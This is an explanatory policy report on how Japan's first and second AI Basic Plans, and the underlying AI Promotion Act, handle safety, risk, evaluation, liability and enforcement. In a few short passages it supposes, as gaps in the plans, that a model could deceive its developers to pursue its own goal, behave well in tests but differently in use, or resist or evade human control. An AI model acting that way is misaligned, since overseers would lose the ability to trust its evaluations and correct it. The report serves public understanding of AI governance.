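# Safety, reliability and risk measures in Japan's first AI Basic Plan

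## What is the AI Basic Plan, and where do its safety measures sit?

The Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan is the Japanese government's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), and its first under an AI law. The Cabinet adopted it on 23 December 2025 and replaced it with a second plan on 14 July 2026. The first plan focuses mainly on growth. In it, as Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reported, ministers conceded that Japan had fallen behind other advanced economies, and even some smaller ones, in developing AI.

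The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025, provisional English translation) treats safety as a condition of catching up in AI. Its argument is roughly that Japan needs people to try AI, because wide use will feed development, but people are anxious about the risks. The government therefore has to spot risks early and secure the "appropriateness" of AI, an umbrella word for transparency, fairness, safety and similar qualities. The plan calls the result "Trustworthy AI", which Japan also hopes to sell abroad. The stated goal in English is to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The Japanese text, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, describes this more plainly as the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI.

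### The Act behind the plan

The plan is based on Act No. 53 of 2025, often called the AI Promotion Act, which Japan's parliament passed on 28 May 2025. A one-page outline from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, gives two reasons for the law: Japan was slow to develop and use AI, and many citizens felt uneasy about the technology. The Act supplements the criminal code and industry-specific laws without changing them. According to the OECD, part of it took effect on 4 June 2025 and the rest on 1 September 2025.

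The Act has 28 articles and, as lawyers point out in Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, no penalties. Four of the articles matter most for safety. In the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), they come to this:

- Article 3 sets the principles: Japan should keep its own research capacity, make its AI industry more competitive and lead in international cooperation, while the government takes measures such as ensuring transparency, because misuse of AI can assist crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement.
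- Article 13 tells the national government to issue guidelines on appropriate development and use, in keeping with international norms.
- Article 16 tells it to study AI trends and cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and to give guidance, advice or information on the strength of what it finds.
- Article 18 tells it to draw up the basic plan.

Before officials began writing the plan, the House of Councillors, Japan's upper house, passed a non-binding resolution on the bill, the *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議*. Members asked the government to give full weight to the benefits of wider adoption when it wrote the plan and the guidelines, and not only to minimise risk. They also asked it to promote research on alignment, which aims to make AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes.

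### What a Cabinet decision does

Under Article 18, the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters drafts the plan, and the Prime Minister asks the Cabinet to decide on the draft and then publishes the plan without delay. The same steps apply to any change. The Act created the Headquarters within the Cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and all the other ministers are members. The Cabinet Office, which handles matters involving several ministries, does its administrative work. Since the same people sit in both bodies, the Cabinet is unlikely to reject a draft that the Headquarters has approved.

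A Cabinet decision in Japan is a collective commitment by all the ministers that directs their ministries, and officials treat it as an instruction. It is not a statute, because the Diet does not vote on it, and it cannot by itself place a legal duty on anyone outside government. Article 18 limits the plan to the government's own policy, the measures "the government should take", and whatever is needed to carry them forward. Every measure in the plan ends with a bracket naming the responsible ministries, and where there are several, a double circle usually marks the lead. For companies, the plan usually uses the verbs "encourage", "support" and "promote". Any duty they have comes from Article 7 of the Act, under which businesses that develop or use AI are to cooperate with government measures.

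The plan sets no budget either. Under Article 10 of the Act, securing funding is a separate task for the government. The only sum in the plan is the initial budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (hereafter "the UK institute"), given as a benchmark. According to the minutes of the Headquarters' meeting on 19 December 2025 (Cabinet Office of Japan, *人工知能戦略本部（第３回）議事概要*, 2025), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers that the government would invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI measures for the time being. She also pointed to over ¥400 billion for AI in a recent economic package. Neither figure was broken down to show a share for safety.

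Follow-up is therefore the main source of pressure on ministries. Chapter 4 of the plan assigns the Headquarters to check progress against "appropriate benchmarks" but doesn't name any. The Headquarters has help from a council of the ministries concerned and an Expert Panel on AI Strategy made up of outsiders from universities, companies and law firms.

### Three principles and four policies

Chapter 2 opens with three principles, and the English and Japanese versions differ slightly on the first two. The English name of the first is "Promoting innovation while mitigating risks". The Japanese name means both promoting innovation and responding to risk, without ranking one above the other or promising that risk will fall. The second principle is an agile response, in which officials follow a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, and adjust quickly as things change. In English, the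 government will "institutionalize" this cycle. In Japanese, it makes a softer commitment to keep the cycle going and aim for an agile approach. The third principle is to run domestic and foreign policy on AI as one, so that Japan becomes a hub for AI from many countries.

Four basic policies follow, each with a short slogan:

- "Adopt AI" (in Japanese simply "use AI"): speed up its use across society, with appropriate responses to risk.
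- "Create AI": strengthen Japan's capacity to develop it, from data centres to applications.
- "Enhance AI trustworthiness": build governance that secures appropriateness, at home and internationally.
- "Collaborate with AI": adapt jobs, industries, education and legal institutions to a society in which people work alongside it.

Chapter 3 lists specific initiatives for each policy, with one section per policy in the same order. It has 63 entries, counting one that appears twice.

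### Where the safety measures are

Most of the safety measures are in Section 3 of Chapter 3, "Leading AI Governance", which has 12 of the 63 entries. Six cover domestic governance and six cover international cooperation, including technical standards, military uses of AI and the Hiroshima AI Process, a framework for AI governance that Japan launched as chair of the G7 in 2023. Three more measures directly related to safety are in the other sections. The table lists the domestic entries from Section 3 first, then those three.

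| Place in Chapter 3 | Measure | Lead body |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3 (1)(i) | Article 16 inquiries into deepfakes and other malicious uses, and responses to the risks | Cabinet Office |
| Section 3 (1)(ii) | Article 13 guidelines and other guidance; encouragement of voluntary efforts by business | Cabinet Office |
| Section 3 (1)(iii) | Action against cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes that use AI | National Police Agency |
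| Section 3 (1)(iv) | Use of AI to improve security in various fields | Cabinet Office |
| Section 3 (1)(v) | A system for evaluating AI models, with the AI Safety Institute at its core | Cabinet Office |
| Section 3 (1)(vi) | Technology to identify AI-generated content and to control AI | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
| Section 1 (1)(ii) | Appropriate procurement and safe use of AI by the government itself | Cabinet Office |
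| Section 2 (1)(v) | Evaluation platforms and testbeds | Cabinet Office |
| Section 4 (2)(ii) | Civil liability for accidents and damage | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry |

The placement of the last three has some logic. Procurement belongs to the policy of using AI because the state is a large customer. The reasoning is that if ministries buy carefully, the AI used by the rest of Japanese society will also become more reliable and transparent. Section 3 also promises, outside the numbered entries, that when officials use AI, the grounds for their decisions will stay clear to the public. The evaluation platforms and testbeds (shared facilities for trying out AI systems) come under development because they are to measure performance as well as trustworthiness. In principle, developers could use the same facility to improve their products that officials use to make AI safer.

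Civil liability, the question of who pays when AI causes harm, is the least settled of the three. The plan commits five ministries and agencies only to "consider" an appropriate framework. The industry ministry leads the group, which includes the Ministry of Justice. Liability may affect how much care a company takes more than any guideline does, but the plan places it among measures on intellectual property and employment, outside the governance section.

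Section 2 also has an entry on developing and evaluating trustworthy AI "based on Japan's culture and customs". This is partly an industrial measure and partly a safety measure, since a model can fail in Japanese in ways that English-language tests miss.

### The AI Safety Institute

Much of this depends on Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small organisation that the government founded in February 2024, soon after Britain and the United States had announced their own. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, hosts it. The minutes of an Expert Panel meeting in November 2025, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要* (2025), list AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, as a panel member under that agency's name. AISI's task is to carry out technical evaluations of AI models. The Act does not mention AISI, so its standing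 comes from government policy. The plan is an important part of that policy and promises to roughly double AISI's staff. The Cabinet Office leads the work to strengthen AISI, and the industry ministry is the only other ministry that the plan names for the job. At the December meeting, Takaichi gave the task to Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI strategy, and Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, and told them to gather people from every ministry, from companies and from universities.

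### From outline to replacement

Officials wrote the plan in about three months. The Headquarters held its first meeting on 12 September 2025, eleven days after the Act came fully into force. The basic plan was on the agenda, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's minutes, *人工知能戦略本部（第１回）議事概要* (2025). The Cabinet Office's discussion outline, *人工知能基本計画骨子（たたき台）*, went to the Expert Panel the same month and already had a section on leading AI governance, in the same position as in the adopted plan. The Headquarters had the Cabinet Office's revised outline, *人工知能基本計画骨子（案）*, by late November, and the Cabinet Office's first full draft, the earlier *人工知能基本計画（案）*, was public by early December.

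On 19 December the Headquarters approved the plan and the Article 13 guidelines without changes in a ten-minute meeting. The Cabinet made its decision four days later.

In Japanese, the closing chapter commits the government to revising the plan every year "for the time being" (*tōmen wa maitoshi*), where the English has "in principle annually". The Japanese wording is firmer about the near future but leaves later years open. At the 19 December meeting, before the Cabinet had adopted the plan, Prime Minister Takaichi asked Onoda for a fuller one by the following summer, with investment targets, institutional reforms and a road map for public and private spending.

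The second plan followed that schedule. The Headquarters approved the draft on 10 July 2026, as the Cabinet Office of Japan's *人工知能戦略本部（第５回）議事概要* (2026) records, and the Cabinet adopted it on 14 July. The first plan had been in force for 203 days. In the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), ministers attributed the revision to the rapid spread of agentic AI, meaning AI that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. They judged that this had made the risks more complex and serious within six months. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) instead emphasised faster deployment of such systems and avoiding dependence on particular vendors or countries.

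The second plan changed the emphasis more than the framework. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) adds a fourth principle, "trial, learning, and iteration", to the original three and keeps the four policies with their slogans. Governance is still Section 3 of Chapter 3, where most of the first plan's safety entries have a recognisable successor.

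## Which risks does the plan name, and what does it say about advanced AI?

The plan deals with risk in one short passage near the end of Chapter 1, which states the plan's aims. The passage groups risks as technical, social or national security risks and gives examples of each, but does not rank them by likelihood or severity.

The technical risks all concern bad output. An AI model may misjudge a situation or hallucinate, which means producing false information that reads as fluently as true information, such as a reference to a court ruling that does not exist. The English translation by Japan's Cabinet Office lists "inappropriate outputs" as a third item, but in the Japanese text this is the general category, and misjudgement and hallucination are two examples of it.

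Most of the listed risks are social, such as discrimination and false information. Cyberattack is the only example of a national security risk. Most of these risks have at least one related measure in Chapter 3, though some of the measures are only loosely related.

| Risk in Chapter 1 | Closest measure in Chapter 3 |
|---|---|
| Misjudgement, hallucination and other inappropriate output | Evaluation of AI models; evaluation platforms and testbeds |
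| Discrimination and bias | No entry of its own |
| Criminal use | Police-led action against crime that uses AI |
| Excessive dependence on AI | Study of how people and AI should divide their roles; education in "human capabilities" |
| Violation of privacy | Review of the consent rules for personal data |
| Infringement of copyright and other property rights | Transparency, payment to rights holders, advice on infringement |
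| Growing burden on the environment | Energy-efficient foundation models (the large general models on which developers build applications) |
| Dis/misinformation | Technology to identify AI-generated content |
| Anxiety about jobs and the economy (Japanese text only) | Surveys of AI's effect on employment; retraining |
| Cyberattack | Better capability to deal with AI-related cyber incidents |

The plan's follow-up is weakest on discrimination. Evaluators may test for fairness as part of "appropriateness", but the plan assigns no ministry to work on bias. The privacy measure partly loosens protection. It commits the Personal Information Protection Commission to reviewing consent rules so that developers can more easily use personal data in work that counts as producing statistics, and to considering how to make sure they follow the rules. The Diet has since passed an amendment that, according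 to the Cabinet Office's English version of the second plan, removes the need for consent to share data for such work and creates penalties for breaking the conditions.

### What the English translation omits

The list of social risks in the Cabinet Office's Japanese text ends with *koyō, keizai fuan* (anxiety about employment and the economy). The English translation omits this item and ends with dis/misinformation. The translation refers readers to the original for accuracy, so the Japanese list takes precedence.

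In both languages, Section 4 of Chapter 3 commits the government to studying where AI replaces workers and where it complements them, and to acting on the results. The health and labour minister, Kenichiro Ueno, named this among the ministry's tasks at the Headquarters' December meeting, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's minutes. But only the Japanese version counts employment among the risks of AI, so a reader of the English alone would take it for a matter of economic adjustment.

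The English translation also leaves out a smaller detail that bears more directly on advanced AI. The Japanese passage describes the whole list as risks brought by "generation by AI and the like", where the English has only "these risks". The Japanese phrase suggests that officials had generative AI in mind, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. A list written with those systems in mind will readily include false answers or forged videos, but is less likely to include systems that take actions of their own.

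### Advanced AI as an opportunity

The plan's opening paragraph presents "AI agents", which can do business tasks autonomously, and "physical AI", which moves robots and other machines, as the notable advances of 2025. Chapter 3 promotes both in medicine, finance, manufacturing, transport and other fields, and treats physical AI as an area where Japan can win. Under the plan, the government will also create public demand for AI robots.

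The plan contains few warnings about AI agents or robots. One entry commits the Cabinet Office to studying an "AI economic sphere" in which agents trade with one another, but it is listed among the measures on industrial structure. No entry deals with agents that go beyond their instructions. The risk list also omits injuries caused by robots or self-driving vehicles, and the nearest measure is a promise to consider civil liability for accidents.

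Four further subjects that are prominent in international debate on AI safety are absent from the Japanese text as well as the English.

The plan has no category for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The word "frontier" appears only in a pledge to open up new frontiers of AI. The plan also encourages open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, without treating the most capable ones differently. Shoji Watanabe (2025) explained in the lecture slides *AIの現状と課題* that two Japanese ministries' guidelines for business already set apart "the most advanced AI systems" and apply the principles of the Hiroshima AI Process to them. Those principles call for developers to identify and reduce risks before release. The plan promotes the Hiroshima process abroad but does not adopt this category.

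The plan also does not mention loss of human control. The Japanese word for control, *seigyo*, does appear in the entry on dis/misinformation, where three ministries are to support work on "control functions of AI". A footnote gives digital watermarks and authenticity checks as examples. These help people recognise AI-generated content and have little to do with keeping an autonomous system under human direction.

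The plan covers deception only as something people do with AI, through fraud and disinformation. It does not address the possibility of a model misleading its developers or users to pursue its own goal.

The plan also does not mention that AI could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It supports foundation models for the life sciences, automated experiments and AI for drug discovery, but does not mention their misuse. It calls AI a "dual-use" technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, but presents this as a benefit, saying that AI can advance security technology and contribute to peace.

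These subjects were already known in Tokyo. Watanabe's slides, dated 10 September 2025, two days before the Headquarters first met, list many of the same risks as the plan, including crime, bias, dependence and job losses. They also list two that the plan does not: humans may become unable to control AI, and unforeseeable events may occur. The slides are marked as including personal views, so they do not establish that officials considered these risks and rejected them. When the upper house passed the Act, it also asked for research on alignment, which the plan does not list either.

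In *「人工知能基本計画骨子」…に対する意見*, the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (2025) objected that the outline's chapter on basic policies leaned heavily towards use and development. It asked the government to describe the risks properly in that chapter and to add the protection of intellectual property. The adopted chapter does neither. Other respondents approved of the outline's aim to balance innovation with risk, a view the Cabinet Office of Japan listed first among the main views in the 603 comments on the outline.

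### Does the broad wording cover the gaps?

A defender could reply that the plan doesn't need to name every danger. Chapter 1 commits the government to tracking risks that shift as the technology advances. It lists transparency, fairness and safety only as leading examples of appropriateness. Section 3 promises a system for evaluating "broader appropriateness" as well as the safety of AI models. This wording leaves AISI free to test whether a model can help to cultivate a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Ministers could also make the plan more specific at each yearly revision.

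This is a fair account of what the plan permits officials to do, but a poor guide to what they will do, because Chapter 3 doesn't assign any ministry to deal with weapons or loss of control. The health ministry's entries, for example, include drug discovery and employment but not the biological misuse of AI. A small institute with a broad mandate also has to choose what to test first, and the plan gives little guidance on that.

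The word "broader" weakens the defence because it extends evaluation beyond safety to qualities such as fairness and transparency. These matter a great deal in ordinary products, but they don't address dangerous capabilities. A model could treat all its users equally, explain its reasoning and make no mistakes, and still give a terrorist instructions that are more dangerous because they are correct. Officials can treat such cases as a matter of "safety", but the plan doesn't define the term.

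### What "Trustworthy AI" means

The plan also doesn't define its central slogan, "trustworthy AI" (*shinrai dekiru AI*, AI that people can rely on). In the risk passage, the term means AI whose appropriateness the government has secured. Elsewhere in Chapter 1, it is closer to a national brand. Japan is to reproduce in AI the reliability its industries are known for by using AI in many workplaces, collecting the experience as data and sharing it between organisations.

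The plan's section on development also links trustworthiness to national sovereignty, security and a good fit with Japanese culture. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan's minutes of the December meeting, communications minister Yoshimasa Hayashi called for trustworthy AI with a strong grasp of knowledge specific to Japan, to avoid excessive dependence on foreign generative AI. Such a model might serve Japan's interests well, but its Japanese origin alone is not evidence that it is safe.

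The most systematic attempt to pin the slogan down is by Tanabe (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, written for the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese think tank. The comparison sets the plan against the five AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Tanabe's full Japanese report matches them as follows:

- Inclusive growth and sustainability correspond to the plan's policy of adapting society to AI and solving social problems with it.
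- Human-centred values and fairness receive strong emphasis, through the government's 2019 principles for a human-centred AI society and the aim of suiting AI to Japanese culture, customs and workplaces.
- Transparency and explainability receive little explicit attention and come in mainly as part of appropriateness.
- Robustness and safety receive strong emphasis, through the strengthening of AISI.
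- Accountability receives little explicit attention, with some points of contact in the policies on governance and social change.

The result on fairness looks too favorable, because the plan has no measure against discrimination. Cultural fit has value, but it does not replace such a measure, since a model can suit Japanese customs very well and still treat men and women differently when it screens job applicants.

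Tanabe suggests that transparency and accountability get little attention in the plan because they concern implementation and so are seldom prominent in a strategy document. That is plausible for the technical detail, but it doesn't explain why the plan is firmer about the state than about companies. The plan promises clear grounds for officials' decisions but has no equivalent for the developers of powerful models. Under these two principles, a developer would disclose what a model can do, report serious incidents and answer for them. Their light treatment is therefore a further gap in a plan that doesn't address frontier AI.

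Tanabe places Japan between the United States and the European Union. Japan's reliance on guidelines resembles the American approach, while its emphasis on human-centred values is closer to the European one, though the EU often makes transparency a legal duty. Tanabe concludes that Japan will need trustworthy AI in use at home and a working evaluation system before it can lead on governance abroad.

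### What the second plan adds

Six months later ministers rewrote the list. The second plan keeps the division into technical, social and national security risks, but its examples now come mostly from agentic AI. The Cabinet Office of Japan's English version gives these:

- Large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions, which can arise when one system acts on the faulty output of another.
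- Blurred responsibility, since it is harder to say who should answer for a decision that an agent has taken, along with effects on employment.
- Autonomous cyberattacks, in which an agent finds a weakness, works out an attack, carries it out and revises it.

Employment is thus also among the risks in the English text. Chapter 1 also mentions AI's effect on human relationships. But hallucination, bias and the environmental burden no longer appear in the passages on risk, so the new list partly replaces the old one.

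The Cabinet Office of Japan received 8,774 comments in five days this time, more than 14 times as many as on the first plan's outline. One of the main views was that AI that carries out chains of decisions and actions needs technical and institutional rules based on the level of human involvement. Another was an objection to a Japanese term for agentic AI meaning "autonomously acting AI", because it implied leaving decisions entirely to the machine. The draft that went to the Headquarters in July uses "agent-type AI" instead.

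The plan addresses weapons in its entry on crime, which now covers "CBRNE terrorism", meaning terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials. This only partly closes the gap. The National Police Agency leads the work, with the Cabinet Secretariat and the communications ministry, and the only example of a response is better handling of AI-related cyber incidents. That would do little against someone who asks a chatbot how to produce a toxin. The plan makes a more useful commitment when it says AISI will evaluate the most capable models with the aim of deterring threats to national security. Biological and chemical tests would fit that aim, though the plan doesn't specify them.

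The Japanese term for these models is vaguer than the English version's "highly capable frontier AI", which sounds like the missing category. In the July draft, the Cabinet Office of Japan called the models that concern officials most *kōseinō AI*, or "high-performance AI", and gave no definition or threshold for deciding which models the term covers. The translators may have applied a stock phrase, since the English also has "highly capable frontier AI semiconductors" where the Japanese means high-performance AI chips.

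The second plan goes further than the first on human control. It calls for control functions in the design of AI models and for technical controls such as guardrails, which block or limit certain behaviour. It also says people should retain responsibility for decisions. A footnote describes three arrangements under discussion. Humans may take part directly in the task ("in the loop"), design and monitor the process while AI does the work ("on the loop"), or keep the initiative and use AI as a tool ("in the lead"). The plan doesn't say which of them should apply to which uses. All three assume that the system will accept human direction, so the discussion doesn't cover the possibility that it might resist or evade control.

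Injury by robots is also still not a named risk, although physical AI is now even more central to Japan's growth strategy. The new Chapter 1 notes that "AI creating AI" has become possible, but presents this only as progress. Neither the risk passages nor the governance section mentions deception by models. A model that behaved well in tests but differently in use could pass the evaluations that both plans rely on.

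## Does the plan oblige anyone to act?

The plan assigns work to ministries but places no new legal duty on companies. Its safety measures apply to AI developers and users mainly through the Act, which has no penalties. In November 2026 officials outlined an amendment that would change this for the most capable models, but it was not yet law.

### How a safety measure reaches a company

In the English version by Japanese Law Translation, the usual route is as follows:

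1. The government writes guidelines. Under Article 13, they must follow "the purport of the international norms" and aim at the "appropriate implementation" of AI research, development and use.
2. Companies decide how to apply them. The plan commits the Cabinet Office and other ministries to publicising the guidelines and encouraging voluntary efforts.
3. If AI harms people, the government studies the case. Article 16 covers infringements of citizens' "rights and interests" that arise from "wrongful purposes or inappropriate methods".
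4. On the basis of the results, the government "is to give guidance, advice" to companies and others, provide information or "take other necessary measures".

Article 16 also directs the government to collect information on AI trends in Japan and abroad, so in principle it could advise a developer before any harm occurs. But the plan applies the article mainly to problems that have already appeared, with deepfakes as its example.

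Only Article 7 addresses companies directly. It says a company "is to endeavor" to use AI actively but "must cooperate" with government measures. *日本の AI 法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026) explains that a company that refuses to cooperate can receive guidance or advice under Article 16, which are also requests.

The Act is stricter with officials. The Japanese text of Article 16 says that the government is to take these measures, not just that it may. However, the article sets no deadline and doesn't say how serious a case must be.

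The nearest thing to a sanction is being named publicly. According to Chambers, the government may disclose a company's name when it considers this necessary. The Act doesn't mention naming companies, so officials would have to rely on their general power to provide information or take other measures. The threat probably works best on well-known firms with customers in Japan, and it would do little against the anonymous operator of an abusive app.

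The Act also gives officials no power to seize documents, inspect premises or suspend a service. Article 25 lets the Headquarters ask people outside government for cooperation where this is "particularly necessary", but not require it. When the lower house passed the bill, its members urged officials to protect trade secrets and avoid demanding too much disclosure.

The lack of compulsion matters more because Japan depends heavily on foreign developers' models. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, the minister in charge told the lower house in April 2025 that the Act covers foreign companies that do business with people in Japan, for instance by offering AI in Japanese. But the Act has no clause that explicitly provides for this, and a company without staff or assets in Japan could ignore advice with few consequences.

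### What the guidelines contribute

The plan leaves most of the practical detail on safety to guidelines. The main ones, the Article 13 guidelines of December 2025, set no absolute standard for what is appropriate. Each organisation is to judge that for itself, based on the nature and purpose of its AI and its own role in society.

Under the guidelines, companies should involve senior managers in oversight throughout an AI system's life, explain its limits and data sources within reason, and prepare for breakdowns. They should also assess the risk of criminal misuse and work on ways to mark AI-generated content. These requests are sensible, but the guidelines set no minimum standard for meeting them, so a developer could claim to comply after very little testing.

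The AI Business Guidelines, a longer and more practical document, rank below them. The communications and industry ministries first issued it in April 2024, and the March 2026 version added risks from AI agents and physical AI. According to *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the communications ministry began another review on 30 October 2026. Its proposal lists precautions separately for developers, providers and users, including giving an agent as few permissions as possible and stopping it when something goes wrong. The update is due in March 2027 and will also be voluntary.

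### Procurement, official decisions and liability

The government has more leverage as a customer than as an issuer of guidelines, because it can make requirements binding by contract. Under the plan, ministries are to buy AI in a way that suits its purpose and the sensitivity of the information involved. The government is also a large customer. The Cabinet Office of Japan said in July 2026 that the state's generative AI platform, GENAI, covered 180,000 government employees.

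The plan sets no minimum tests for government suppliers, and companies that don't sell to the state are unaffected. A contract for an AI office assistant is also unlikely to restrict what the same developer releases to the public.

The plan's promise to keep the grounds for official decisions clear could also affect suppliers. An official who rejects an application with the help of an AI assessment should be able to explain why, which is hard unless the supplier documents how the system works. But the promise has no lead ministry, and the plan gives citizens no new right to challenge an unexplained decision.

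The plan promised only to consider a framework for civil liability. On 9 April 2026, the industry ministry published a guide on the subject, which One Asia Lawyers Group describes as an interpretation of existing law for cases in which AI injures a third party. The guide separates AI that assists a person from AI that a person relies on or that replaces them. The distinction matters because someone who checks each result is better placed to catch a mistake than someone who has handed over the task. The guide creates no new liability, but it may help companies and insurers predict how a court would treat them.

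AI agents complicate the question because they can commit a person to a purchase that nobody approved. The second plan calls for continuous study of who should bear responsibility in such cases and moves the lead from the industry ministry to the Cabinet Office. A new government panel on AI and digital reform first met on 24 November 2026. Its two main subjects are liability for contracts made by AI agents and how far AI may do work reserved for licensed professionals, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026). The panel aims to settle its basic approach by the end of the year.

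### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process adds pressure through disclosure. It has a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and since February 2025 they have been able to use a website run by the OECD to report publicly on how they follow it. The questions they answer include how they identify and test for risks, protect their models and handle incidents.

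The first reports appeared on 22 April 2025. One Asia Lawyers Group counts 19 organisations behind them, seven of them Japanese companies, and 24 by December 2025. The first 19 included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank.

The list therefore includes several of the most important frontier AI developers. The reports make it easier to compare their stated practices, but the companies write the answers themselves. Taking part is also voluntary, and a developer with poor practices has an obvious reason not to.

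The framework could become more important if Japan makes reporting compulsory. Both houses of the Diet asked the government to accept Hiroshima reports, as far as possible, as fulfilling any reporting duty in Japanese law, so that companies don't have to supply the same information twice.

### What frontier developers must do elsewhere

The EU, South Korea and California place legal duties on developers of the most capable models. The table compares those duties with Japan's in late 2026.

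| Place | Main duties on frontier developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Cooperate with government measures | None |
| EU | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor incidents and submit the results to the government | 30 million won |
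| United States (California) | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state | $1 million per violation |

The EU duties come from the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Lawmakers have since postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

South Korea's approach is closer to Japan's than it appears in the table. Its science ministry told Digital Today that it had kept duties and sanctions to the minimum necessary, and the fine is tiny for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The Korean government can still demand information that the Japanese government can only request.

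The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. A presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy, but did not itself cancel them. California's law took effect in January 2026 and matters well beyond the state because several leading developers have their headquarters there.

Japan gets some benefit from the European and Californian rules without passing a law of its own. If a developer tests a model more carefully because of those rules, Japanese users get the safer model too. But the confidential incident reports go to authorities in Europe or California, and the Japanese government has no legal right to the same information.

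### Is voluntary compliance enough?

Speed is the main argument for Japan's approach. The Headquarters can adopt guidelines in one meeting, and ministries updated the business guidelines about three months after the Cabinet adopted the plan. A new statute must pass the Diet and may be out of date by the time it takes effect. The EU has postponed rules on high-risk uses, which suggests that detailed rules can also be hard to apply on time, but its duties on general-purpose models remain in place.

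Supporters can also point out that privacy, copyright and criminal law already apply to AI, and that some of those laws carry penalties. A broad AI statute might make a company answer to two regulators for the same conduct. Experts whose views the Cabinet Office summarised in April 2026 wanted the Headquarters to prevent such double regulation as each sector writes its own rules. They also favoured "co-regulation", in which government and business develop rules together, because the technology is so uncertain.

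Requests for voluntary action have had some success. The governing Liberal Democratic Party's white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), mentions that requests from the government and the party led foreign companies to make some improvements after AI videos resembling famous Japanese works spread online.

The same white paper, however, calls on the Cabinet Office to consider penalties and other effective measures against malicious companies that ignore requests under Article 16. Its main reason is that governments in Europe, the United States and China have broader powers to demand information, so in an emergency Japan could know less than they do about a model that its own people are using. The party also wants the government to keep studying whether companies whose AI serves as important social infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements.

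The white paper also rejects waiting for a serious accident before legislating. For frontier AI, this is the strongest objection. Privacy and copyright law don't require a developer to check, before release, whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and advice given after an attack or outbreak would come too late. When cooperation is voluntary, the government also gets the least information from companies that have the most to hide.

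Some of the government's advisers want both lighter and stricter rules, depending on the risk. *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (Ochiai, Nakamuro, Ashizawa and colleagues, 2026), by seven members of the Regulatory Reform Council, recommends replacing detailed technical requirements with rules about results. It also says that modernising regulation should include new or stronger rules where the risk calls for them. The experts in the Cabinet Office's April paper also favoured trying things first, but urged caution over risks to life, health and human rights. Several of these positions are compatible, because a narrow duty on a few frontier developers would leave most Japanese companies under guidelines.

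### What the second plan adds

The second plan commits the government to reviewing its AI rules "proactively and continuously", including the Act itself. The Act already had a review clause, and the lower house had asked the government to consider regulation if existing laws and guidelines could not handle new risks. The second plan makes such a review an ongoing task for the Cabinet Office and links it to the arrival of more capable models.

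On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance to take safety measures. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), the draft also provided for reports to the government, official recommendations and orders backed by penalties.

A week later the group had a fuller outline, which 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). It covers providers, including foreign ones, of high-performance AI that someone could misuse for cyberattacks or CBRNE terrorism. Penalties would apply only to companies that fail to report or that disobey an order. A developer with weak safeguards would therefore not face an immediate fine, because officials would first have to notice the problem and order a change. That makes the quality of the reports, and officials' ability to check them,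 very important.

On 27 November a government panel on AI strategy outlined a draft bill to amend the Act, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT Home's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, described the bill's core as compulsory safety measures and reports of serious incidents. It also listed loss of control over AI among the threats behind the bill, a risk that the first plan did not mention.

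IT Home's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), an earlier report based on Kyodo, noted that different companies may do the basic research, train the model and sell the final service, and that in mid-November officials had yet to decide which of them to regulate. Officials also still had to work out how to protect Japanese users if the law covered American developers.

The second plan's other additions are less advanced. One is a mechanism to get ministries to re-examine their own rules. Under the design the Cabinet Office presented in April, the Headquarters gathers information on technology, incidents and foreign policy, then sets a direction and asks ministries to check whether their rules still work. Ministries report back on what they have improved, and the Expert Panel gives advice. The second plan describes these checks as voluntary, so the Headquarters would rely on encouragement even within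 the government. The panel that met on 24 November appears to be part of the wider reform effort, but its work on agents and licensed professions covers only a small part of what the mechanism is meant to address.

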